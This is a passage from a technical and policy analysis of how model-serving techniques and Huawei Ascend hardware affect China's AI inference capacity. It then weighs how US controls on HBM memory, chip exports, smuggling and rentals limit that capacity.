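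Slow memory is good enough for prefill. With 16-bit arithmetic, eight chips of either type need 52 milliseconds to process the 1,500-token letter with Llama 3 70B. Eight 950PRs can read the weights in 11 milliseconds while they calculate. In decode, reading the weights limits the speed, so each step takes at least 11 milliseconds on the 950PRs and 4.4 on the 950DTs.

The amount of HBM this saves depends on the workload. If 64 users at a time submit the letter and ask for a 300-token summary, each request takes 52 milliseconds of prefill on eight 950PRs and about 26 milliseconds of decode on eight 950DTs. An operator would want two 950PRs for every 950DT, so two-thirds of its chips would need no HBM. A typical coding-agent call from Zhu and colleagues' logs takes 0.10 seconds of prefill and 0.30 seconds of decode, so only a quarter of the chips would need no HBM.

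Epoch AI expects half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be 950PRs, which is more than agents like these would need for prefill. Chip owners could use the surplus for slow decode. Eight 950PRs can hold 26 conversations of 100,000 tokens each and generate about 13 tokens per second for each user.

Splitting the work also requires moving the KV cache from one group of chips to the other, which takes much less time when the cache is small. For Llama 3 70B, the 33 GB cache of a 100,000-token conversation would take about 80 milliseconds to cross a 400 GB-per-second link. The 89 MB cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take 0.2 milliseconds.

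### Pooling hundreds of weaker chips

Pooling memory across many chips reduces the HBM needed for inference only if each HBM stack does more work as a result. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, and any two chips can exchange data at 400 GB per second. The system has about 1,230 TB per second of memory bandwidth, roughly twice as much as an Nvidia rack with 72 B300s. But it needs 3,072 HBM stacks to provide that bandwidth, while the Nvidia rack has 576 larger and faster ones.

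Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over more chips reduces the memory each chip needs for the model's weights. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei did this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same size and design as DeepSeek-V3. An ordinary server with eight 910Cs would have to hold every expert, which would fill about two-thirds of its memory. Huawei instead spread the experts and some duplicates over 320 dies (160 chips), with one expert per die in each layer, which left most of the memory free for caches.

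The pool also sends more tokens to each expert. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second per chip in decode, at just under 50 milliseconds per token, which implies about 97 users per chip. With 160 chips, the average expert receives nearly 500 tokens in each step. In an eight-chip server with the same number of users per chip, it would receive 24.

Generating each user's text faster greatly reduces a chip's total output. When Zuo and colleagues required each token within 15 milliseconds, each chip could serve only about eight users and produced 538 tokens per second. Prefill ran at 6,688 tokens per second per chip. Relative to the chips' arithmetic speed, both the prefill result and the 50-millisecond decode result were better than published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The 910C has about a quarter more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the H100, which gives it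 some advantage in this comparison. The tests also used contexts of about 4,000 tokens, far shorter than those of coding agents.

Pooling works only if the chips can exchange tokens fast enough. DeepSeek wrote software that sends tokens for one group of experts while the chips compute with another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for general inference, in tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips. The paper calculates that, for the largest V4 model, each GB per second of link speed is enough to hide the communication behind 6.1 trillion operations per second. At that ratio, the 910C's 400 GB per second would be enough for about 2,400 trillion operations per second, more than the chip can perform. However, the calculation covers the volume of data and not the time each message takes to arrive, which can still slow decode when messages are small.

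Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei cannot connect that many chips at full speed in every direction, so messages between distant chips pass through several shared switches. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works, and that larger systems use more power and fail more often. There may be little reason to serve models on a system this large, because once each die holds one expert, spreading the experts over more dies brings little benefit.

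### Chips that keep the weights in SRAM

SRAM is fast memory built into the logic die. Patel and Singh describe the chips of two American companies, Groq and Cerebras, as an extreme use of SRAM because they keep the weights and cache on the die. Such chips need no HBM and read their memory far faster than an H100 does.

The drawback of SRAM is its low capacity. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM, so it takes more than 600 of them to hold Llama 3 70B at 16 bits. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. Four wafers can hold the model, but the remaining 36 GB has room for only one conversation of 100,000 tokens, compared with 15 on eight H100s.

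Davies and colleagues included both approaches in their limit study. For Llama 3 70B with 4,000-token contexts, an advanced wafer-scale design reached 1.6 times the HBM baseline's top speed per user, and at such speeds it was at least ten times as energy-efficient. At ordinary speeds, the SRAM designs were nearly ten times less cost-effective than those with DRAM, and they could not serve the model at all with 128,000-token contexts. SRAM is therefore a good choice for serving a few users who will pay for very fast text, but not for serving a population. Switching to SRAM would also let China avoid its memory shortage, but it would require many advanced logic wafers, which SMIC can make only on older machines.

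### Phone memory, graphics memory and stacked memory

The phone memory (LPDDR) that the 950PR probably uses and the graphics memory in Nvidia's RTX6000D both fall far below the density threshold in the December 2024 rule, and neither requires through-silicon vias. But an operator would have to buy about 17 950PRs to match the memory bandwidth of eight H100s, and pay for all their logic dies and links. Huawei's published roadmap shows no later Ascend chip with this kind of memory, though Epoch AI thinks a severe enough shortage could change that.

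In the Microsoft Research proposal by Li and colleagues, several processors would share a large pool of LPDDR6, a type of phone memory, through a new bridge chip, and each would keep only a small amount of its own fast memory. A model always uses its layers in the same order, so the hardware can fetch each layer's weights just before the processor uses them. In simulations, four processors with this memory matched or beat a server with eight H200s, and the design reduced local memory by up to 93 percent.

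Nobody has shown that the bridge chip works at scale. It would have to deliver data about as fast as HBM does, so the hard part becomes building extremely fast links rather than stacking memory. The design could still be worthwhile for a country short of HBM.

Manufacturers could also bond DRAM on top of the logic die, where the connections are shorter and far more numerous than those at its edge. Davies and colleagues model such a chip with 30 TB per second of bandwidth but only 36 GB of memory. By the same method as in the earlier examples, eight of them running Llama 3 70B would have room for four 100,000-token conversations and could ideally produce about 3,500 tokens per second in total. Eight H100s hold 15 such conversations but produce only 640 tokens per second. The stacked chips would also be hard to cool, because the memory sits on the part of the package that generates the most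 heat.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a method that compensates for rounding errors, reduces weights from 16 bits to three or four with minimal loss of accuracy. GPTQ can convert a model with 175 billion weights in a few GPU-hours. The intermediate results of the model's calculations are harder to shrink, because a few are often about a hundred times as large as the rest, and a scale that fits the large values rounds the small ones too coarsely. Later methods scale the large values down and the corresponding weights up, or calculate the large values separately.

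Chinese developers already use these methods widely. Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit integers for the 910C, and its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek trained V4 to work with 4-bit expert weights. V4.1-Flash uses 4 bits for its long-range cache but 8 bits for its short-range cache, because rounding did more damage to the short-range cache.

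The chips convert the 4-bit cache back to a more precise format before computing attention, so they do not need special circuits for 4-bit multiplication. This makes the method easy to use on many kinds of hardware, but it saves only memory and bandwidth, not arithmetic.

### Reading only part of the cache

With sparse attention, the model compares each new token with short index keys for all the cache entries and reads only the highest-scoring entries. DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighbouring tokens into single cache entries. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and read a selection of the entries, while others merge many more and read every entry. With a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size of the cache in a common 16-bit design with grouped-query attention.

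Scanning the index takes a lot of computation in very long contexts. In the second half of V4.1-Flash, one layer scans the whole index and passes up to 16,384 candidates to later layers, which select 512 of them. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per token by only a quarter.

Quantization and sparse attention save different things, as the table shows for Llama 3 70B on eight H100s. The calculations are for conversations of 100,000 tokens and as many users as the memory can hold. With sparse attention, each layer is assumed to read 512 entries and store one 68-byte index key per token, as in V4.1-Flash. Bytes read per token are the total bytes the chips read in a step, divided by the number of users.

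| Version of the model | Users | Bytes read per token | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and cache | 15 | 42 GB | 640 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit cache | 18 | 35 GB | 770 |
| 4-bit weights and cache | 73 | 8.7 GB | 3,090 |
| 16-bit, with sparse attention | 15 | 10 GB | 2,670 |
| 4-bit, with sparse attention | 69 | 1.1 GB | 24,500 |

Shrinking only the weights has little effect because the caches take up most of the memory. Shrinking the caches as well lets the server hold almost five times as many users. Sparse attention cuts the data read from memory to a quarter, but it doesn't make room for more users because the whole cache stays in memory.

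The last row is far too optimistic as a forecast. A step would take less than 3 milliseconds, so delays between chips would take up much of that time. 4-bit numbers also need scaling factors, which add about an eighth to their memory use. An operator can't simply switch on sparse attention for Llama 3, because the developer would have to train the model to use it. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start.

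### Checking several guesses at once

In speculative decoding, a small and fast drafting model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one step. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If each guess has the same chance a of being right and the drafting model makes k guesses, the average step produces

tokens per step = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

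If speculative decoding guesses five tokens at a time and each guess has an 80 percent chance of being accepted, it produces an average of 3.7 tokens for each reading of the weights. The chips also read each user's cache only once for all the guesses, which speeds up the part of decode that batching cannot help. Each user's cache still takes up as much memory as before.

Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, some of it wasted on wrong guesses. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured DeepSeek-V4 on Nvidia and AMD chips and found large gains from speculative decoding when the chips served few users quickly. On AMD's chips, it tended to reduce output with large batches, which left little spare computing capacity. DeepSeek's drafting model for V4.1-Flash proposes five tokens and estimates how likely the main model is to accept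 each one, and the server checks fewer of them when it is busy.

Speculative decoding suits Nvidia's chips better than Huawei's. If eight H100s serve the 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B with ordinary attention, fill their memory with 100,000-token conversations and check six tokens per user in each step, the arithmetic takes about 22 milliseconds, which just fits within the 24 milliseconds they spend reading memory. Under the same conditions, eight of Huawei's 950DTs hold more conversations and have half the arithmetic speed, so they need 82 milliseconds for arithmetic and 36 for reading memory. They would have to check fewer tokens per step for the arithmetic to fit within the reading time.

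### Moving the cache to cheaper memory

The server's ordinary memory and solid-state drives (SSDs) can hold the caches of idle sessions, but not those of sessions generating text. An H100's connection to ordinary memory carries about 64 GB per second, roughly a fiftieth of its HBM bandwidth, so decoding from there would be about fifty times slower.

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps the long-range caches of active sessions in HBM and stores a copy on SSDs for at least 72 hours in case the user comes back. The short-range caches, which are useful for only a few minutes, go into a tenth of each server's ordinary memory. If the server has already deleted a short-range cache, it recomputes an approximate version from the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek found that this barely affected the quality of the answers.

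Some weights can also be stored outside HBM. Besides its main network, V4.1-Flash has lookup tables with 196 billion weights, which would take up 196 GB of HBM at 8 bits each. The text alone determines which rows the model will use, so the server can keep the tables in ordinary memory and fetch those rows in advance. This would not work for experts, because the model selects them only as it reaches each layer.

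### DeepSeek's service on Ascend chips

By December 2026, DeepSeek was combining most of these methods on Huawei hardware to serve paying customers. On 1 December it released the code that runs V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. The system handles large volumes of user traffic and earns 118 yuan (about $17) per card per hour at off-peak prices, according to 叶's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026).

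*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), describes a service whose average request contained 98,400 tokens. The service found 97.2 percent of input tokens in its cache, so its chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and a single stream of text then ran at 137.9 tokens per second. Without the cache, the chips would have had to process 35 times as many tokens, and the first token would have taken much longer.

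*DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei and DeepSeek built a system of 128 Ascend 950DT cards for the service. DeepSeek took the figures from two hours of operation on 1 December. It also gave a median wait of 205 milliseconds for an unnamed competing system.

DeepSeek's service is strong evidence that a Huawei system can serve a large model quickly with long contexts. It took about 7 milliseconds per token at 98,400 tokens of context, while the strictest limit in the 2025 tests by Zuo and colleagues was 15 milliseconds at about 4,000 tokens. The newer chip and the newer model both contributed to the faster speed. The service is weaker evidence about deployment capacity, because revenue per card depends on prices as well as output, and two hours may not be typical. The 950DT also uses HBM, so the service gets more output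 from scarce memory but still needs it.

Other Chinese companies cannot copy the whole system yet because DeepSeek withheld parts of the software that stores caches across machines, coordinates prefill with decode and balances the load. Those parts matter a lot, since the service depends heavily on its cache.

### When everyone can use the same savings

Companies with unrestricted chips can use most of these methods too. DeepSeek's serving software runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). Shan and colleagues found that software improvements alone raised DeepSeek-V4's output on Nvidia's B200 from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks. If a method doubles output on both sides, China's share of the total stays the same and the absolute gap doubles.

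These methods do not always help Nvidia and Huawei equally. As software reduces the bytes per token, arithmetic becomes the limit, and Nvidia has a larger lead in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. But China is shorter of HBM than of logic dies, so a method that replaces HBM, such as prefill on the 950PR, lets Huawei sell chips it could not otherwise have made. Nvidia gains less from such methods, though it is also short of memory. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship because of cost and limited supply.

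Relative capacity matters when two companies compete for the same customers, or when two countries' AI agents search for flaws in each other's software. Memory savings available to both sides do little to change who is ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 will have 1.4 percent of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output that year. Halving the bytes per token for everyone would not change that ratio.

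Absolute capacity matters when a government or company needs only a certain amount of AI for a task, such as monitoring its own population's messages. Suppose a state wants to run a million agents at once, each with 100,000 tokens of context. Based on memory capacity, it would need about 530,000 H100s with the original Llama 3 70B, 110,000 with the 4-bit version, and only about 8,000 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. By Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 production, Huawei makes about 8,000 Ascends every two days. American companies can now run far more agents too, but that doesn't affect whether this state can do the task.

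The model still has to be good enough for the task. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks but trails them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. A cheap model that is good enough today for a fixed task, such as sorting messages, will still be good enough next year, but it may not be good enough to find flaws that a better-equipped defender has missed.

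Using fewer high-end chips for serving can also help a country catch up in research. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that moving inference to domestic chips could free high-end chips to develop the next generation of models. Companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can also move some from serving to research, but each freed chip matters more to a Chinese developer that has only a few.

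## Whether memory controls limit deployment more than processor controls

The United States can limit how much AI hardware reaches China by restricting sales of HBM stacks, or by restricting finished chips based on their arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. The HBM rule has probably done the most to reduce the inference capacity that Huawei can build. But it does not apply to the memory inside imported chips, so chips imported under a few large licences could add more capacity than the rule removes.

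### Which kinds of work each control affects

Decode depends more on fast memory than prefill does, so restricting HBM looks like a way to limit deployment in particular. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes close to a natural experiment because the version without HBM has the same arithmetic speed as the version with it, but only 40 percent of the bandwidth.

One argument against the HBM rule is that a country without HBM could still pretrain large models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. The chips process thousands of tokens at once, as in prefill, so they can perform many operations with each byte. For example, some of Llama 3 70B's weights form square tables 8,192 numbers wide. Multiplying such a table by 4,096 tokens at 8-bit precision takes about 4,000 operations per byte, even counting the data for the tokens themselves. The 950PR, the version without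 HBM, has a ridge point of only 625 operations per byte.

Huawei may even have enough of these chips. The 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 have the arithmetic speed of about 380,000 H100s. In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the largest AI data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was equivalent to about 275,000 H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s.

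Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI considers this mainly a software problem, which Huawei could eventually fix.

Reinforcement learning is a more lasting obstacle, because it is mostly inference and Patel and colleagues consider phone and graphics memory unsuitable for it. A developer that pretrained a model on 950PRs would still need chips with HBM to generate the attempts the model learns from, and those chips could not serve customers at the same time. A shortage of HBM also leaves fewer 910Cs and 950DTs for every purpose, including pretraining. The HBM rule therefore slows the later stages of development as well as deployment.

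Limits on arithmetic speed have the opposite bias. Nvidia at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s to China in 2024, CSIS reports. The table compares a million H20s with other chips:

| Chips | H100s with the same arithmetic speed | H100s with the same bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| One million H20s | 150,000 | 1.19 million |
| One million chips at the April 2025 bandwidth limit | up to 150,000 | 420,000 |
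| One million H200s | 1 million | 1.43 million |
| Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends of 2026, as estimated by Epoch AI | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

A million H20s would have slightly more total memory bandwidth than all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, but a sixth of their total arithmetic speed. The 2023 rules allowed the H20, so they seriously limited training but hardly limited decode.

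A bandwidth limit like the one of April 2025 is in principle the most selective of the three controls, since it restricts what decode needs. But it applies to each chip separately, and three chips just under the limit together have more bandwidth than one H20. A buyer would have to pay for extra processors and links, but could still build a large service unless the government also limited the number of chips.

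### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Epoch AI compares Huawei's possible output with Nvidia's, on the assumption that Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. It splits the gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and what each chip does with a gigabyte of it. Usable memory is what remains after losses in manufacturing and packaging. These are Nvidia's estimated advantages:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
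|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic speed per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total arithmetic speed | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Apart from rounding, total arithmetic speed is the first row multiplied by the second, and total bandwidth is the first row multiplied by the fourth. In 2026 nearly all of the gap comes from the shortage of memory. In these figures, Huawei even gets slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia, because Epoch AI assumes Huawei uses eight-layer stacks, which have the same bandwidth as taller ones but hold less.

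By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic speed per gigabyte is almost as large as its advantage in memory. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia that year, it would still have only a ninth of Nvidia's arithmetic speed and about a third of its bandwidth.

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia depends heavily on the measure. By arithmetic speed, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. By bandwidth, it is 1.4 and 3.2 percent. The first row of the table implies that its memory capacity rises from 1.4 to 9 percent of Nvidia's. For a service with very long conversations, where capacity determines how many users fit, Huawei would therefore be much closer to Nvidia in 2028 than the comparison by arithmetic speed suggests.

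The 2028 figures depend on an Nvidia chip that doesn't exist yet, the Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes it will have a bandwidth of 31 TB per second but considers 22 to 41 TB per second possible, which would put the total bandwidth gap at roughly 23 to 42 times.

Huawei and Nvidia also make up only part of their countries' industries. In Epoch AI's model for 2026, Nvidia uses about 52 percent of the world's HBM, and most of the rest goes to other companies outside China. Huawei gets a little over three-quarters of Chinese production. By those shares, the world produces over 100 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories do.

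### The gap with every source of memory

In 2026 Huawei also has its foreign stockpile, smuggled stacks and slower memory from Chinese factories. Adding up the specifications of all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate gives these shares of Nvidia's output:

| Measure | Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | All Huawei chips with HBM | All Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 0.5% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
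| Memory bandwidth | 1.4% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Memory capacity | 1.4% | 5.1% | 11% |

Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's full output is four times what Chinese HBM alone would support. More than half of the capacity in the last column is the 950PR's slow memory, so Huawei's share of fast text generation is far below 11 percent. Bandwidth is the best single measure for ordinary decode, and Huawei produces about one-eighteenth as much of it as Nvidia.

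A year earlier, McGuire reached a similar result for arithmetic speed, putting Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's output under aggressive assumptions, including two million Ascends in 2026. These are shares of a single year's production, and the tables leave out the older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies also have.

### How much the HBM rule changed

An 18-fold gap doesn't show how much difference the rule made, since Huawei would have trailed Nvidia even without the rule. The strongest evidence that the rule mattered a great deal is the forecast by Patel and colleagues that Huawei would have enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 but enough Chinese HBM for at most 300,000.

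Five million 910Cs would have as much memory bandwidth as about 4.8 million H100s, or 23 percent of the bandwidth of Nvidia's 2026 output. Epoch AI's later and much higher estimate of Huawei's actual production comes to only 5.6 percent. By these figures, the HBM shortage kept Huawei from building about three-quarters of the bandwidth it otherwise could have.

That is probably an upper bound on the effect of the rule itself. Five million 910Cs need at least 40 million HBM stacks, which is about a fifth of the world's HBM, measured in gigabytes, in Epoch AI's model. Without the rule, Huawei would still have had to outbid other buyers for that memory during a shortage.

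The forecast also assumes that SMIC can make all those logic dies. Patel and colleagues think SMIC needs to devote only a small share of its advanced capacity to Ascends. McGuire is more doubtful and suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier 910B and 910C dies. If McGuire is right, Huawei would have run short of processors long before it reached 5 million chips, and the controls on chipmaking equipment would be responsible for more of the limit on deployment.

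Huawei's actions since then suggest that memory was the tighter limit. Half of its chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate have no HBM, and it has reportedly asked some customers to find their own. Huawei would have little reason to do either if it had plenty of HBM and too few logic dies.

China's government also seems to consider the HBM rule harmful. In August 2025 Chinese officials asked for looser HBM controls as part of a trade deal, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people. China was concerned that the controls made it harder for companies such as Huawei to develop AI chips, according to the Reuters account carried in Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes an insider who called loosening the controls "a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

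Beijing did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, which is decent evidence that memory was the tighter limit. But negotiators' requests also depend on what they think they can get, and Beijing may have thought Washington would never give way on lithography.

### The worldwide memory shortage

AI companies' demand for HBM has made other memory scarce too. AI Frontiers explains that manufacturers moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which raised the price of ordinary DRAM. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, has had to consider using less memory per chip. Early reports gave the Rubin Ultra 1 TB, but Epoch AI says Nvidia has since explored versions with as little as 192 GB.

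When Samsung had spare HBM in 2024, a stack that the HBM rule kept it from selling to China might have gone unsold. Because of the shortage, another company will buy that stack in 2026, so the rule now shifts memory from Chinese chips to other companies' chips. The rule also costs the South Korean manufacturers less than it would in a normal market, which should make it easier to keep their cooperation.

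In China, the shortage raises the price of smuggled HBM stacks and of the phone memory that Huawei uses as a substitute for HBM. It also encourages CXMT to keep making ordinary DRAM.

When memory is short, exporting finished chips also hurts American customers more, because the HBM3E in every H200 sold to China could have gone into a chip for someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 conditions protect American orders and factory capacity for logic dies, but they don't separately cover memory, which may be scarcer.

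### How long the controls can last

The HBM rule will matter less as Chinese factories improve. If Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks as much as Epoch AI expects, China will need much less foreign memory by 2028.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips each year with the combined arithmetic speed of 12 to 18 million H100s, which is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. The calculation is rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the chip it would be making.

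China's disadvantage in processors looks more durable than its disadvantage in memory. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Nvidia should also be able to put more silicon in each package and to stack logic dies two years before Huawei does.

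But this disadvantage comes mainly from controls on chipmaking equipment. The limits on finished chips keep China from making up for it with imports, and they last only as long as the US government wants them to. In 2025 the administration reversed its restrictions on H20 sales within three months. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of critical materials.

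The HBM rule has held up better than the processor controls, even though Beijing has asked for it to be relaxed. It has an advantage in American politics because no American company depends on selling HBM stacks to China, whereas Nvidia wants to sell chips there.

Chinese retaliation could still put pressure on all the controls. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures after the United States restricted rented computing in November. About a week later, Beijing instead extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the new rules. If the United States needed those metals badly enough, it might offer to allow HBM exports in return.

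### How much smuggling would matter

HBM is easy to control at the factory because so few companies make it, but once it ships it may be harder to control than finished chips. Stan writes that the smugglers in The Information's report had couriers and commuters carry packages into mainland China in luggage and car boots. HBM stacks run no software that could report their location, and the original seller has no further contact with them once a Chinese company has built them into an Ascend processor.

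CSIS also cites reporting on at least eight networks smuggling finished Nvidia chips, each with deals worth more than $100 million. In every smuggling method CSIS had seen described, the chipmaker had already received its full price, so its only financial reason to prevent smuggling was the risk of a fine. BIS's largest administrative penalty at the time was $300 million, while Chinese companies spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI chips. CSIS also notes that a customer willing to buy a Huawei chip with smuggled memory might prefer a smuggled Nvidia chip, which is faster. Strict enforcement against only one of these two products could therefore move buyers to the other.

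In a scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories. Measured by arithmetic speed, its chip output would rise from the equivalent of just under 1 million H100s to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB.

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei would not be competitive even if smuggling gave it eleven times as much memory. But that much memory would raise Huawei's output from 3.2 percent of Nvidia's to about 35 percent when measured by memory bandwidth, and would bring it level with Nvidia's when measured by memory capacity. Smuggling on that scale would therefore be a very serious failure of the control as a limit on inference.

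It is also close to impossible, because Huawei would have to smuggle almost as much HBM as Nvidia buys, or around 40 percent of the world's output. That would cost about $450 billion at the smugglers' price of November 2026, which was about $167 per GB. It is more plausible that smuggling doubles Huawei's supply, which would raise its share of bandwidth to a little over 6 percent. That would help Chinese users a good deal but do little to change the balance with the United States.

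For imported chips, a bandwidth limit is fairly simple to enforce, because a laboratory can measure the bandwidth before export. The government can also ask who will use finished chips. Under the January 2026 rule, an applicant must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, is sceptical about enforcement in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, and it is hard to see how American officials would check a Chinese data centre's customer records after the sale.

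### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls give China a reason to develop its own versions of the restricted products. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned of "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors", in an interview that CSIS quotes. China's Commerce Ministry instead accuses the United States of using national security as a pretext and disrupting the global chip supply chain, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

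Some evidence from memory supports Teter's view. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested controls on HBM. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) describes CXMT turning to custom stacked memory because it could not get some HBM tools. Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonding machines, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter, although its machines have other uses. Epoch AI adds that Chinese AI developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find faults in them, which should help Huawei improve its software.

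Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for its own chips began before the controls and will continue whatever the United States sells. That is true, but the controls could still have sped it up, and any speedup should be weighed against how much memory they kept out.

If the HBM rule brought CXMT's expansion forward by a year, it would have added fewer than 5 million stacks to Chinese output in 2026, based on the earlier calculation from SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts that CXMT would make about 1.4 million stacks in 2026 and 6 million in 2027. Without the rule, Huawei might have wanted 40 million foreign stacks in 2026. Even if it could have bought only a quarter of them, or 10 million, the rule would have kept out twice as much memory as it caused China to make. The comparison becomes less favourable to the rule in later years, because a year's head start adds more stacks when CXMT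 is expanding quickly.

The self-sufficiency argument also applies differently to HBM stacks and finished chips. Selling Nvidia chips to China could take customers from Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with them. Samsung's stacks are a component of Ascends, so selling them would help Huawei make more chips, although it would take business from CXMT. Someone who wants to keep China dependent on Nvidia therefore has good reason to support the HBM rule. AI Frontiers makes this point about the H200, whose sale the administration defended partly as a way to counter Huawei. Huawei would be a much stronger competitor if it could buy all the HBM it wanted.

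### How chip sales and rentals can undo the HBM rule

The HBM rule's most serious weakness is that the United States can let more memory into China with one decision to allow exports of finished chips than the rule keeps out. About 200,000 H200s have as much total memory bandwidth as the 240,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026. About 800,000 H200s would match the bandwidth of Huawei's entire output that year.

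McGuire's scenario of three million H200s would bring 18 million HBM3E stacks into China. That is 5 million more than Chinese companies stockpiled before the rule, and each stack would be larger and faster than those in the stockpile. IAPS argues that even sales within the January rule's 50 percent limit would "dramatically improve China's capabilities". McGuire rejects the reasoning behind the sales, arguing that Huawei's small output is evidence that the controls are working and no reason to loosen them.

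AI Frontiers proposes basing the limits on the best chips and tools China can make in large quantities. Patel and colleagues similarly suggest that Washington should allow better chips only once China can produce a competitive one in volume. To limit deployment, such a rule would need to count bandwidth and memory capacity as well as arithmetic speed. It would also need a limit on the total, because a million permitted chips add up to a lot of memory even if each has little.

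Renting chips abroad gets around the HBM rule in a similar way, though the November 2026 rule now limits large rentals. Patel and colleagues see one advantage in renting over selling: the United States can cut off access later. They also expect China to stop companies from sending large amounts of Chinese data abroad, which would make rented chips more useful for training or serving foreign customers than for serving China's own population.

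The HBM rule is therefore strongest when combined with limits on finished chips. Without the rule, Huawei could use foreign memory to build its own chips for decode, as it did until the end of 2024. Chinese companies would also have less need for Huawei's chips if they could import finished chips without limit.

### Serving a stolen model

Someone who steals the weights of a leading American model can't easily change its form of attention. The number of chips they need to offer the model to millions of people therefore depends heavily on how large a cache it requires.

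The HBM rule would barely affect a criminal group. The group would rent or buy finished chips, probably outside China, and could start with a few dozen. A cloud company that checks its customers is more likely to stop the group than any control on memory.

A Chinese state agency would have access to many more chips. If the model needed as much cache as Llama 3 70B, the HBM-equipped Ascend chips from 2026 alone would have enough memory for about two million agents with 100,000 tokens each. With only Chinese HBM, that year's chips could hold about half a million agents. The agency would have to take these chips from Chinese companies that were using them for their own models, unless the stolen model was good enough to replace those models.
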